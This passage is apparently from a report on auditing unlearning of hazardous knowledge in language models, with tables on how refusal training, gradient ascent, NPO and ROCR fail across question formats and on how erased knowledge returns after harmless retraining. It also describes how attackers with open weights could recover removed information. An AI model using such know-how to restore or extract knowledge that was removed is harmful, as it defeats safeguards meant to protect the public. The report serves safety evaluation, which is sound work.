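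The last two forms are revealing because the model has to produce different tokens. Training that makes "1947" less likely after King's name may not make the model less likely to answer "A" when A is the label for 1947.

The table shows how far, in percent, the probability of the correct answer fell on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The figures in parentheses are for knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

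| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| ROCR | 71 (3) | 60 (8) | 25 (3) | 29 (2) |

Refusal training made the model reluctant to answer questions in general, so it looks fairly effective if one measures only direct questions about the targets. On multiple choice, scores fell almost equally for the targets and the knowledge the model should have kept, so there is hardly any sign that the model had forgotten the targets. An audit needs to compare the two in every question format it uses. On another model, Mistral, NPO cut spelled-out answers about the targets by 80 percent, but it also cut the answers the model should have kept by 72 percent.

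A poor choice of question forms can also make a method seem both more effective and less harmful than it is. After refusal training, scores on two general multiple-choice tests barely changed, while the score on a free-response test fell significantly. A developer who measured removal with direct questions and damage with multiple choice would think the method had removed a lot and harmed little.

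ROCR, Ye and colleagues' own method, changes the weights so that the model treats one person as another, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. It did best in every column, but its effect was still much smaller in the last two columns. On multiple-choice questions, the average probability the model assigned to the right answer fell from 71 to 54 percent. ROCR also produces misleading substitute answers, which a developer should avoid for safety information.

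### Supplying one part

The fourth check matters most for combinations, because users will often have one part already. In the harmless trial with baking soda and vinegar, a direct question would be what happens when the two are mixed. To supply only one part, the developer might instead describe a cook who pours vinegar into a bowl of white powder, sees it foam, and wants to know what the powder was. The developer should also test the reverse, supplying the baking soda and asking for the vinegar.

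A correct answer could be recalled from training or worked out from other chemical knowledge. To tell which, the developer can ask for an immediate answer and then let the model write out its reasoning. If it succeeds only after reasoning, it is probably rebuilding the combination. This test works less well on the strongest models, which can often join two facts without writing anything down. A better test is to compare the model with a similar one trained on text that never mentions the combination. If the second model answers correctly just as often, the first is probably deriving the answer from the separate facts, and further unlearning of the combination itself will not help.

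The facts on the inference paths found earlier are good material for these questions, as are forms of reasoning that no path covers, such as elimination.

### Knowledge that returns after training

The last check is for knowledge that none of the questions have brought out. The developer briefly trains a copy of the model on harmless text that does not contain the combination, then repeats the earlier checks. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of unrelated, harmless training restored hazardous knowledge in language models.

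*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) shows how this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. The researchers trained two-layer networks to recognize combinations of on-off inputs. A typical network had 16 inputs and four clauses, each a combination of four inputs. It had to output yes whenever all the inputs of at least one clause were on. In networks this simple, researchers can see in the weights which neurons detect which clause.

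Kodama and colleagues then erased one clause in three ways, choosing settings so that the network stopped recognizing that clause but still recognized the others. The first method was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network to recognize the clause more strongly, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The third, distillation, trains a new network to imitate the old one using only data without the erased clause.

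Finally, they trained the networks for up to 60 more epochs (passes through the training data). They counted a clause as recovered when the network recognized at least 80 percent of its examples. These are the results for clauses that share no inputs.

| Method | Distance from original weights | Trained on the erased clause | Trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | All recovered, median 7 epochs | 46% recovered, median 37 epochs |
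| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | All recovered, median 10 epochs | 83% recovered, median 14 epochs |
| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | All recovered, median 17 epochs | None recovered |

The distance compares the pattern of weights for the erased clause before and after unlearning. It is 0 if the patterns match and 1 if they are unrelated. After gradient ascent, the network no longer recognized the clause, but the pattern that encoded it was almost unchanged.

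Kodama and colleagues tested whether the clause had come back by chance, which could happen if the extra training moved the weights at random and undid a shallow change. They measured the direction in which the weights moved, and nearly all the movement was along the line between the erased network and the original one. They conclude that training on the other clauses tends to restore the original encoding, which includes the erased clause.

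Any network can learn a clause from examples, so a network that relearns an erased clause may not have retained any of it. How quickly it relearns the clause is more informative. The distilled network, which had never seen the clause, took 17 epochs, while the network unlearned with gradient ascent took only 7. The difference suggests that the second network had retained something of the clause. A developer can apply the same test to a language model if a comparable model that never learned the material is available.

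These networks are tiny, and Kodama and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to large models. But the result fits the earlier finding that language models trained on filtered data resist relearning far better than models protected only after training, even with further training on text about the dangerous subject.

Even harmless training text about the separate parts of a combination may improve the model's ability to work out how they fit together, so the comparison model should get the same extra training. If only the unlearned model improves, the old knowledge has probably come back.

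### What a passed audit supports

A developer who finds no correct answers in *n* independent tests can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failures, the limit is 0.1 percent. At that rate, a user who tries 1,000 questions still has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer. The limit also applies only to questions like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

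The developer of a hosted model can at least limit how many questions users ask, but anyone can download an open-weight model and question it without limit. They can also give the model the removed information from another source. For a combination, that may be a single sentence saying that two things belong together.

Changing the weights can't stop someone from finding that sentence elsewhere. The developer can still use the added-value test to measure how much the removal depends on the sentence being hard to find. One group gets the sentence and ordinary tools, and the other gets both plus the unlearned model. If the second group does much better, the removal protects only against people who don't have the sentence. If the two groups do equally well, the model adds little for someone who has it.

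An agency that passes its audit can claim that nobody can use the audited tables and the assumed outside knowledge to narrow a hidden figure beyond the required range. A developer's claim has to be weaker because it rests on samples. It should state the forms of question tested, the number of attempts, the kinds of user, the outside information they had, and the amount and type of further training. If the tests recovered nothing, the developer can say so for those conditions and give the highest success rate consistent with the results.

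For open weights, the claim also needs a date, because recovery methods improve after release. Eckert and colleagues report that their method for filling gaps in County Business Patterns satisfies the totals exactly, whereas the 2006 method did so only approximately. Their method can process every year from 1975 to 2016 in a day, using tables that the Bureau published long ago and cannot withdraw.
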